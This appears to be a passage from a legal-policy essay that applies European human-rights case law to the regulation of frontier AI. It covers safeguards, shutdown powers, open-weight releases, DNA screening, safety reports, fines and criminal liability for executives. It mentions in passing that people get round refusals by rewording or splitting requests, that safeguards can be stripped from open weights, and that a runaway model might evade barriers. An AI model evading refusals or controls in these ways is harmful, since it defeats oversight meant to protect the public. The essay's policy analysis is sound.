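The EU's Code of Practice gives all three safeguards as examples of how to reduce systemic risk, while California's law leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer. Neither sets a minimum level of performance, so a company could install safeguards as inadequate as Malta's masks. People often get round a model's refusals by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. A stronger law would require evidence that the safeguards withstand sustained attempts by skilled attackers.

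If the safeguards fail, someone has to be able to stop the model. The European Commission can do so in the EU, but officials in Britain and California have no such power. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

Governor Newsom, who vetoed that bill, now supports something similar. On 18 November 2026 he released recommendations from a state agency and a group of experts that would require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). According to Johnson (*Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026), the state would use this power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.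 These are only recommendations, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

A shutdown procedure does well on the *Öneryıldız* test because a company can build it cheaply and rehearse it before an emergency. However, it stops only the copies the company controls. A sudden halt could also endanger people if hospitals, for example, depended on the model. Officials would also need milder options, such as disabling one ability or limiting access to approved users.

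The legal threshold for stopping a model matters as much as the means of shutting it down. Anthropic's draft bill, for instance, sets the threshold at a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of catastrophe. Tech Times UK points out that evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk after completing their assessment, however long ago the threat emerged.

The word "imminent" could be read too narrowly. The mayor of Ümraniye asked a court to close the tip eight months before it exploded. If the judge had needed to find that an explosion was imminent, he or she might well have refused the request, since nobody could say when it would happen. The Strasbourg judges regarded the danger as immediate long before the explosion because the gas was already there and nobody was controlling it. A Convention state that borrowed Anthropic's wording would need to make clear that it covers this kind of danger.

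### Before a release that nobody can reverse

A power to halt is of little use against an open-weight model once people have copied it. Anyone with the weights can also often remove the developer's safeguards with modest further training. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes that Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to adopt.

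Current law has few requirements specific to these releases. The AI Act leaves the decision to release to the developer, and California requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they review safeguards before deciding to deploy a model. A company could meet California's requirement by testing the model with its safeguards in place, even though attackers would use a version without them.

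A better rule would make the company test the model with its safeguards removed. The law could also require a trial period during which people use the model only through the company's servers, so that the company can still withdraw it if something goes wrong. Testing without safeguards would also be useful for any model whose weights someone might steal.

The case against strict controls is that open models let independent researchers look for faults, can help people defend computer systems, and save smaller companies from depending on a few American suppliers. These are good reasons to confine the strictest checks to models that would substantially help an attacker once their safeguards were removed. They don't justify treating an irreversible release like one that a company can correct the next day.

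### Defences outside the company

European governments can't stop a foreign company from putting a model on the internet, but they can protect what an attacker would need or try to damage. Paragraph 90 supports this approach because it requires practical measures to bind "all those concerned", not only the operator.

The main defence against cyberattacks is to find and repair software weaknesses before attackers use them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, companies that host models, businesses that offer them to the public, and users to secure the systems they control. The proposal follows an internal test in which OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI thinks AI may help defenders more than attackers for a brief period. Sharing duties this widely could shift some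 blame away from developers, so users' duties should add to developers' duties rather than replace them.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee adds that using AI to find security flaws protects essential services only if someone can identify the affected systems and install the repairs. A list of flaws does not help a hospital repair an old scanner that the manufacturer no longer supports. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act deals with part of this problem. Since September 2026 manufacturers of digital products have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and from December 2027 they must handle vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period.

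One defence against biological weapons is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Someone who gets instructions from a model may still need to buy genetic material, and a supplier can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Many large suppliers already do this voluntarily. British guidance from 2024 recommends screening but does not require it. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory.

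Of these measures, screening is the closest match for the gas drain. It already exists and is affordable, and a state has authority over suppliers in its territory. It also works whichever model the attacker used, including an open-weight model from abroad. But like the dam at Tyrnauz, it needs maintenance. In 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The researchers then worked with suppliers to fix the software, which afterward missed far fewer.

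| Measure | European Union | California | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in the model | **Compulsory** for models with systemic risk, though the developer chooses them | The developer must describe its safeguards and follow its description | No specific duty |
| Power to halt a model | **The Commission** can restrict or withdraw it | None, but the governor's recommendations include one | None |
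| Checks before open-weight release | The developer's own risk assessment | The developer's own review | No specific duty |
| Repair of software flaws | **Compulsory** for makers of digital products from December 2027 | Not in the frontier AI law | Operators of essential services must manage security risks |
| DNA screening | Proposed | Not in the frontier AI law | Voluntary guidance |
| Public safety reports | Summaries where the risk makes them necessary, under the voluntary Code | **Compulsory** | No duty on developers |

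### What the public learns from a safety report

California requires more public disclosure about AI risk than Europe does. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the EU Code send fuller documents to the AI Office, but they publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. European residents may therefore lack much of the information their regulator has.

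These reports are much more useful to specialists than to everyone else. A biologist can see whether a company tested if its model could help someone with pathogens, and may notice if the test was too easy. But a score on a company's own test doesn't show how likely an attack is, or how much the model adds to what someone could find in a library. Companies also use different tests and thresholds, so a reader often can't tell which of two models is more dangerous.

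The state also has a duty to inform people at risk. In *Cannavacciuolo* the Court wanted the authorities to explain the danger and what they were doing about it, in a form people could use. Technical documents on company websites do not provide that explanation. From January 2027 California must publish a yearly summary of critical safety incidents, but the state will combine and anonymise them, so residents may not learn which model was involved. Officials could inform people better by comparing the leading models in plain language and explaining what remains unknown.

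Some people could act on such information. A hospital could repair a system after a warning about a new kind of cyberattack, and a patient might stop relying on a model that gives unsafe medical advice. But people cannot avoid an engineered virus by reading a safety report, so for dangers of that kind, publication is useful mainly because it helps voters, journalists and scientists press for better protection.

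California lets companies remove material from the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The EU Code also lets companies leave sensitive commercial information out of their summaries.

Publishing the exact method that testers used to defeat a safeguard could help an attacker, which is a good reason to hide it. Protecting a company's revenue is a weaker reason. In *Vilnes*, commercial competition did not excuse Norway for letting diving companies keep their decompression tables from divers. EU law on environmental information is stricter still, since an authority can't refuse a request for information on emissions merely to protect commercial confidentiality. Legislators could apply the same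 principle to AI by requiring companies to publish the results of tests for potentially lethal abilities. Companies could withhold technical details that would help an attacker, and a regulator would check what they had withheld.

### Whether AI has an equivalent of the gas drain

An engineer could have drawn the missing part at Ümraniye, and the Turkish regulations described it. Nobody can yet specify the missing safeguards for frontier AI as a whole. Refusals sometimes fail, tests can't rule out a dangerous ability, and no one has shown how to keep control of a model far more capable than its developers. A government could reasonably object that it cannot compel a measure nobody can specify. The decided cases support this objection, because the drain, the dam and effective protection from asbestos were all familiar technology. Even supporters of regulation accept part of it. *A Safety and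 Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, criticizes the lack of an agreed AI equivalent to the hazard categories for nuclear facilities, each of which has required safeguards.

The objection treats AI as a single hazard, but engineers can specify useful measures once they ask how a particular disaster would happen. DNA screening makes it harder to turn a model's advice into a pathogen, software patches fix the flaws a cyberattack would exploit, and a verified barrier can keep a test isolated from the internet. None of these is perfect, but in *Öneryıldız* the Court required only a measure that could have been effective. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) similarly argues that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

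*Cannavacciuolo* makes reducing uncertainty part of the state's duty. A government that doesn't know which safeguards work should pay for research, coordinate the bodies responsible and tell the public what it finds. The American proposal would have federal agencies and national laboratories publish AI hazard levels within six months, with safeguards for each level and checks against real incidents. Six months seems optimistic for a field that still disagrees about how to measure danger, but a rough scale that officials revise regularly would give companies definite safeguards to install.

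This reply is much stronger for weapons and cyberattacks than for loss of control. There is no outside defence against a runaway model comparable to DNA screening for pathogens, and barriers and shutdown procedures work only if the model can't get round them. The surest precaution may be to slow down or stop certain work. California's recommendations include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input, and Amodei wants speed limits to prevent its full form. A state could impose such a limit on companies it can regulate, but the burden might be enormous and the benefit would depend on what other countries did. Judges applying paragraph 107 would probably leave that decision to governments. They would have less reason to excuse a state that had also neglected the less burdensome precautions.

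## Which sanctions count as effective deterrence

A company has little financial reason to obey a safety rule if breaking it costs little. Paragraph 89 of *Öneryıldız* therefore requires a framework that deters threats to life, and paragraphs 91 to 96 explain how a state must respond after a death. The Court has reviewed penalties ranging from small traffic fines to long prison sentences, but no known case concerns a penalty for an AI developer.

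### Two fines of 9.70 euros

After the explosion at Ümraniye, the public prosecutor thought two offences applied to the authorities. Neglect of official duties carried three months to a year in prison, while negligent homicide carried four to ten years if more than one person had died. Because the suspects held public office, he had to pass the case to an administrative council, which charged only the two mayors, and only with neglect of duty. The European Court of Human Rights could not see why, and Turkey never explained. The people who had lived below the tip, including Öneryıldız, remained under suspicion of negligent homicide until a time limit expired in 2003.

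The mayor of Istanbul argued that he could not be guilty of negligence because he had not intended to be negligent. In April 1996 the trial court rejected this defence and compared both mayors with someone who shoots into a crowd and then denies meaning to kill. It nevertheless gave each mayor the minimum prison term of three months, converted it into a fine of about 9.70 euros, and suspended the fine because it did not expect them to reoffend.

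The Strasbourg judges called these fines derisory, but they objected more to the charge of neglect of duty. That offence did not cover endangering life, so the trial left open whether anyone was responsible for the deaths. Turkey might therefore still have breached Article 2 even if the fines had been much larger. A Turkish court had also awarded Öneryıldız and his surviving sons about 2,285 euros in compensation, which the authorities had still not paid when the Grand Chamber ruled. The Court held that a claim for damages, whatever its outcome, could not count as the judicial response to these deaths.

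### When a state must prosecute

Under paragraph 91, a state that may be responsible for a death must respond by enforcing its safety rules and punishing breaches of the right to life. Under paragraph 92, if nobody caused the death intentionally, a civil claim, an administrative remedy or disciplinary action may be enough without a criminal trial.

Paragraph 93 is stricter about dangerous activities for which public authorities are responsible. Officials go beyond carelessness or an error of judgment if they fully realised the likely consequences, had the power to prevent them, and failed to use it. The state may then breach Article 2 by charging no one, even if the victims can sue.

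The state has a duty to investigate (paragraph 94), and any trial that follows must also protect life through the law (paragraph 95). Relatives have no right to have a particular person prosecuted, and not every prosecution has to end in a conviction or a given sentence (paragraph 96). But national courts must not let offences that endanger life go unpunished. The European Court of Human Rights checks whether those courts examined the case carefully enough to preserve the law's deterrent effect.

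Paragraph 93 refers to state officials, so it does not directly cover the executives of a private AI company. Later cases close much of this gap. In *Smiljanić v. Croatia* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights repeated a 2019 Grand Chamber ruling that a criminal investigation may be necessary when a private individual voluntarily and recklessly disregards a legal duty.

Suppose a developer's tests show that a model can substantially help someone make a biological weapon, and its executives release the model anyway, in breach of a legal duty to reduce that risk. If people then died in an attack that used the model, the state would probably need to open a criminal investigation. If the executives had instead tested the model properly and misread an ambiguous result, a right to sue for damages might be enough. The case is harder if one team knew about the danger and another approved the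 release, because each individual might have been merely careless even though the company as a whole had all the information it needed.

### Two explosions and a dangerous driver

*Mučibabić v. Serbia* (2016) concerned an explosion that killed eleven people in Belgrade on 23 June 1995. The state intelligence service had arranged for two companies, Grmeč and JPL Systems, to make rocket fuel in secret, although neither had a licence. To find the cause, the police appointed a commission that included JPL's two co-owners. In 2000 the public prosecutor decided, on the basis of secret evidence, not to charge anyone. Serbian law allowed the father of one of the dead men to take over the prosecution.

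The trial began in 2004. The Serbian courts held nine hearings, cancelled or postponed twenty-one, and restarted the trial six times. They acquitted the defendants in 2013 for lack of evidence, and an appeal was apparently still pending when the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2016. The Court found that the delay breached the procedural duty. The political sensitivity of the case did not excuse the delay, and the Court considered it a further reason to act promptly. The accident happened before Serbia ratified the Convention, so the Court could not consider whether the rules on explosives had been good enough.

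Albania responded much more vigorously to an explosion at Gërdec, near Tirana, that killed 26 people and injured about 300 on 15 March 2008. According to the Court's judgment in *Durdaj and Others v. Albania* (2023), a private company, Albademil, dismantled old army ammunition there under a government programme. Neither the company nor the site had the necessary licence. Some of the workers were children. Workers had no training after the company moved on to larger shells, and nobody stopped them from carrying matches.

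Prosecutors brought twenty-nine defendants to trial, and the courts convicted most of them. After appeals, the head of the state company that supervised the work had a ten-year sentence and Albademil's site manager a twelve-year one, of which they served about six and seven years respectively. The courts did not convict any of the main defendants of homicide, but the European Court of Human Rights accepted this because the convictions for breaking safety rules specifically referred to the deaths. It also found the prison terms acceptable for grave negligence, as opposed to intentional killing. The Court intervenes only if a punishment is manifestly disproportionate to the offence, so it would rarely object to a sentence for being a few years too short.

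Albania still lost the case. Its courts had separated the victims' claims for damages from the criminal trial, so the victims could not question witnesses or present evidence at that trial. The former defence minister, whose orders had assigned the site to the project, had also never stood trial over the explosion. His re-election to parliament in 2009 renewed his immunity, and prosecutors did not ask parliament to lift it again. They charged him with abuse of office in January 2023, almost fifteen years after the explosion.

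The trial court fined Albademil 25 million leks, about 1.2% of the property damage, and the appeal court reduced the fine by a third. The trial court also banned the company permanently from public contracts and for ten years from any work with munitions. The bans were probably the heavier punishment, since the company's business was dismantling ammunition. The Strasbourg judges did not assess the company's fine separately, so *Durdaj* offers little guidance on how large a corporate fine has to be.

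*Smiljanić* is more useful on that point, although the offender was a driver. A well-known Croatian businessman drove drunk through a red light in Zagreb in July 2012 and killed a motorcyclist. The police had recorded more than thirty traffic offences against him over the previous twelve years. He had paid fines of about 13 to 130 euros for seventeen of them. The authorities had taken away his licence twice, once for three months and once for three days, and had let about ten cases lapse. In 2011 a court let him keep his licence after another drink-driving offence because it wrongly believed he had no earlier convictions.

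Croatian law already allowed much tougher measures. The European Court of Human Rights found that the small fines "obviously had no deterrent effect" and that the authorities should have taken a more comprehensive approach, such as cancelling the driver's licence, requiring treatment for alcohol abuse or imposing heavier penalties. The motorcyclist's family did not have to prove that he would have lived if they had. The Court also found a breach in how the authorities responded to the motorcyclist's death. The trial court had sentenced the driver to two years in prison, a year below the normal minimum, without carefully considering his record, and he did not start serving the sentence until a year after it became final.

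A regulator that repeatedly imposed the same small fine on a developer that kept breaking the rules would have much the same problem. But the authorities in *Smiljanić* could see a long record of failure, so a single modest fine for a company's first offence would be much easier to defend.

### Why a small fine may change nothing

Economists usually explain deterrence by comparing what an offender can expect to pay with what the offence is worth. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

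probability of detection × size of the penalty > gain from the breach

Suppose a developer can earn an extra $40 million by skipping a month of safety tests, and the regulator has a one-in-five chance of finding out. The penalty has to exceed $200 million to make skipping the tests unprofitable on average. If better inspection doubled the chance of detection, a penalty of just over $100 million would be enough. But if the law caps the penalty at $1 million, skipping the tests would be profitable even if the regulator were certain to find out.

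People don't calculate this exactly, and many would obey a safety rule without any threat. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity. Delay may also weaken deterrence, which is one reason the delays in Serbia matter. A fine that might be imposed in ten years would hardly affect a developer's decision to release a model this month if it is racing a competitor.

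Bad publicity can add to the penalty without a larger fine. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration began issuing press releases about workplaces that had broken safety rules. Johnson (2020) measured how other employers reacted in *Regulation by Shaming*. According to a magazine article about the study, Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the agency's policy was to issue a press release for any violation that led to a fine of at least $40,000. The agency sent the releases to local media and trade publications.

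That cutoff allowed something close to an experiment, because a workplace fined just above $40,000 is probably much like one fined just below it, but the agency publicises only the first. If employers elsewhere improve more after the publicised case, the press release is the likely reason. Johnson found that after a press release, other workplaces complied substantially better and had fewer injuries. The agency would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Employers seem to have been trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers. In its summary of the research, the American Economic Association adds that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might reduce the effect.

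Frontier developers might be unusually sensitive to such reactions because they depend on researchers whom rivals would hire. But the press already covers these companies constantly, so an official announcement might add little. There are also only a few frontier developers, whereas one press release about a factory can influence many similar employers. The study therefore supports publishing AI violations, but it would be a mistake to assume that each announcement would have the same effect as 210 inspections of AI companies.

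California's yearly summary of safety incidents will be anonymous, so companies will face little public shame for them. But naming every company that reported an incident would give companies a reason to report fewer. Regulators would do better to name companies that broke a rule or concealed an incident, and to leave those that reported promptly unnamed unless the public needs a warning.

### Eight minutes of revenue

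The EU's maximum fine depends on a company's size, while California and New York use fixed amounts:

| Law | Maximum fine | Who can seek or impose it | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission | Breaking the rules for general-purpose models, refusing information or access, or ignoring an order to reduce a risk |
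| California | $1 million for each violation | The state attorney general, in court | Failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow the company's own framework, or making a false statement |
| New York, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | The state attorney general, in court | Largely the same as in California |

New York's legislature had approved maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, but the governor's amendments cut these to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois contributes to deterrence by requiring independent audits, because an auditor who doubles the chance of discovering a breach doubles the expected penalty, whatever the maximum fine.

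Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, or about $128,000 a minute. A $1 million fine would therefore equal about eight minutes of the company's revenue, and New York's $3 million maximum for later violations would equal less than half an hour.

The EU's percentage-based fine looks far more serious. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would total $68 billion over a year. A 3% fine would be just over $2 billion, or about eleven days of revenue. Even if the company put its chance of paying at only one in ten, the expected penalty would be about $200 million.

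However, the EU calculates the maximum fine from the previous financial year's revenue, which greatly favours a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, according to the same Fortune article. Four such quarters would total $5.6 billion, and 3% of that is $168 million. By the third quarter of 2026, the company was taking in that much every twenty-two hours or so. The EU could correct this by using revenue from the twelve months before the decision.

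Revenue overstates what a company can easily pay. Anthropic made an operating loss in that quarter, so even a moderate fine would have increased its losses. California's maximum also applies to each violation, so fines for several breaches could add up. But it isn't obvious whether a company that skips the same test for thirty days has committed one violation or thirty. The maximum fine would equal eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue for one violation and about four hours for thirty.

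No authority is known to have fined a frontier developer under these laws, so there is little enforcement to learn from. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the wording of its framework was ambiguous. The dispute shows how a vague framework can weaken a penalty, because the attorney general has to prove what the company promised before proving a breach.

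A Convention state that copied California's $1 million maximum fine would not automatically breach Article 2, because the Court has never set a minimum fine and would also consider the state's other powers, such as prosecution or withdrawal of a model. Stopping all of Anthropic's sales for one day would cost the company about 185 times California's maximum fine, although it would also hurt customers who had done nothing wrong. A state with low fines and no power to restrict a model would find it much harder to explain what was supposed to deter the largest developers.

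### Harm that a company cannot pay for

Liability has one clear advantage over a fixed fine because the amount a company owes grows with the harm. If an accident causes $5 billion of damage, a court can order the company to pay $5 billion. Strict liability also raises the chance that the company will have to pay.

The EU will adopt part of this approach from 9 December 2026, when member states must apply new rules that extend strict liability for defective products to software, including AI systems. Victims must still show that the product was defective and caused their injury, but a court can presume either point if proving it would be excessively difficult for technical reasons. The rules are therefore less demanding for developers than the Future of Life Institute's model bill. They cover injuries to individuals and would help most in ordinary accidents, such as an AI medical product that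 recommends a dangerous dose.

For the largest disasters the incentive is much weaker. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets, and its model has a 0.2% chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster. A new safeguard would halve that chance and cost $200 million a year. It would reduce the expected harm to the public by $500 million a year, which is more than it costs. But the company can't pay more than its $50 billion, so the safeguard would reduce its expected losses by only $50 million a year. Even under strict liability, a company interested only in profit would not buy it.

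Compulsory insurance could reduce this problem. An insurer that might have to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect the developer's precautions and charge more if they are poor. American nuclear operators must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site and contribute to a common fund after a serious accident. Together, these make about $16 billion available. But the law limits the industry's liability to roughly that amount, so victims or taxpayers would bear any costs above it.

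Insurers also need to estimate the risk, and they have almost no records of disasters involving frontier AI, compared with decades of records on car crashes. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. If nobody was willing to sell the insurance, requiring developers to carry it would amount to a ban. A government could provide the cover itself, but taxpayers would then bear the largest losses. Cheap cover might also make a developer less careful if the premium did not depend on its safety record.

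Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has suggested making companies pay for dangerous conduct before it causes a disaster that would bankrupt them. If a model caused a small accident that could easily have killed thousands, a court could add punitive damages for the larger risk. This would give the company a financial reason to avoid disasters that it could never pay for. But the court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen, and experts would probably disagree about it by a factor of a hundred or more.

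Liability also has a limited role under Article 2. In *Durdaj*, the European Court of Human Rights declined to rule on whether Albania had failed to protect some of the victims, because Albanian courts had already acknowledged the state's responsibility and awarded them compensation. But those awards did not settle the complaint about the criminal proceedings. Damages alone might therefore be enough for honest mistakes, but not when executives or officials knowingly put lives at risk.

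### The case for prosecuting executives

An executive can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders, and the threat of prison remains even when the company has no money left. This makes criminal liability attractive for the disasters that fines and damages deter least. It also affects the person who decides whether to release a model, who might otherwise collect a large bonus if the release goes well and leave the company to pay if it doesn't.

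The EU's rules for general-purpose models and the laws in California and New York provide for fines but not prison. The Sanders and Casar bill would jail people who violate its ban. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee suggested criminal penalties for misusing models, which would apply mainly to users. General criminal law covers some other cases, since a person in Britain whose gross negligence kills someone can face prosecution for manslaughter whatever technology was involved. But prosecutors would need to connect one executive's conduct to a death, even if thousands of people had helped build the model and a criminal had misused it.

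Opponents worry that executives would protect themselves instead of the public. They might avoid asking for test results that could later appear in court, or tell staff not to write down their doubts. Companies might stop reporting incidents voluntarily. Cautious people might refuse senior safety jobs and leave them to less careful people. These concerns are serious because regulators depend heavily on information from the companies.

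A prosecution can also punish the wrong people. In the Gërdec case, Albademil's site manager went to prison for about seven years, while the prosecution of the minister made little progress. At an AI company, a prosecutor might find it easier to convict the engineer who misconfigured a test than the executive who had cut the time allowed for checking it. A law could reduce this risk by requiring each developer to name a senior executive who is personally responsible for approving releases.

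The best answer to most of these objections is to define the offences narrowly. A state could make it a crime to lie to a regulator, conceal a dangerous test result or defy an order to withdraw a model. Prosecutors could prove these offences without establishing how likely a catastrophe was, and an executive could easily avoid committing them. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 can already make senior managers criminally liable if their company fails to respond properly to the regulator's demands for information.

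For deaths, the law should also cover executives who knew that a model posed a serious danger to life and recklessly released it without required safeguards. Paragraph 93 sets nearly the same threshold for public officials, and the ruling that the Court repeated in *Smiljanić* suggests a similar one for private individuals. A developer that tested carefully, reported its findings and still misjudged the danger would owe damages or a fine, but its executives would not go to prison. The offence would also need to cover executives who deliberately avoided learning about the danger, since otherwise they could reduce their risk of prosecution by ordering fewer tests.
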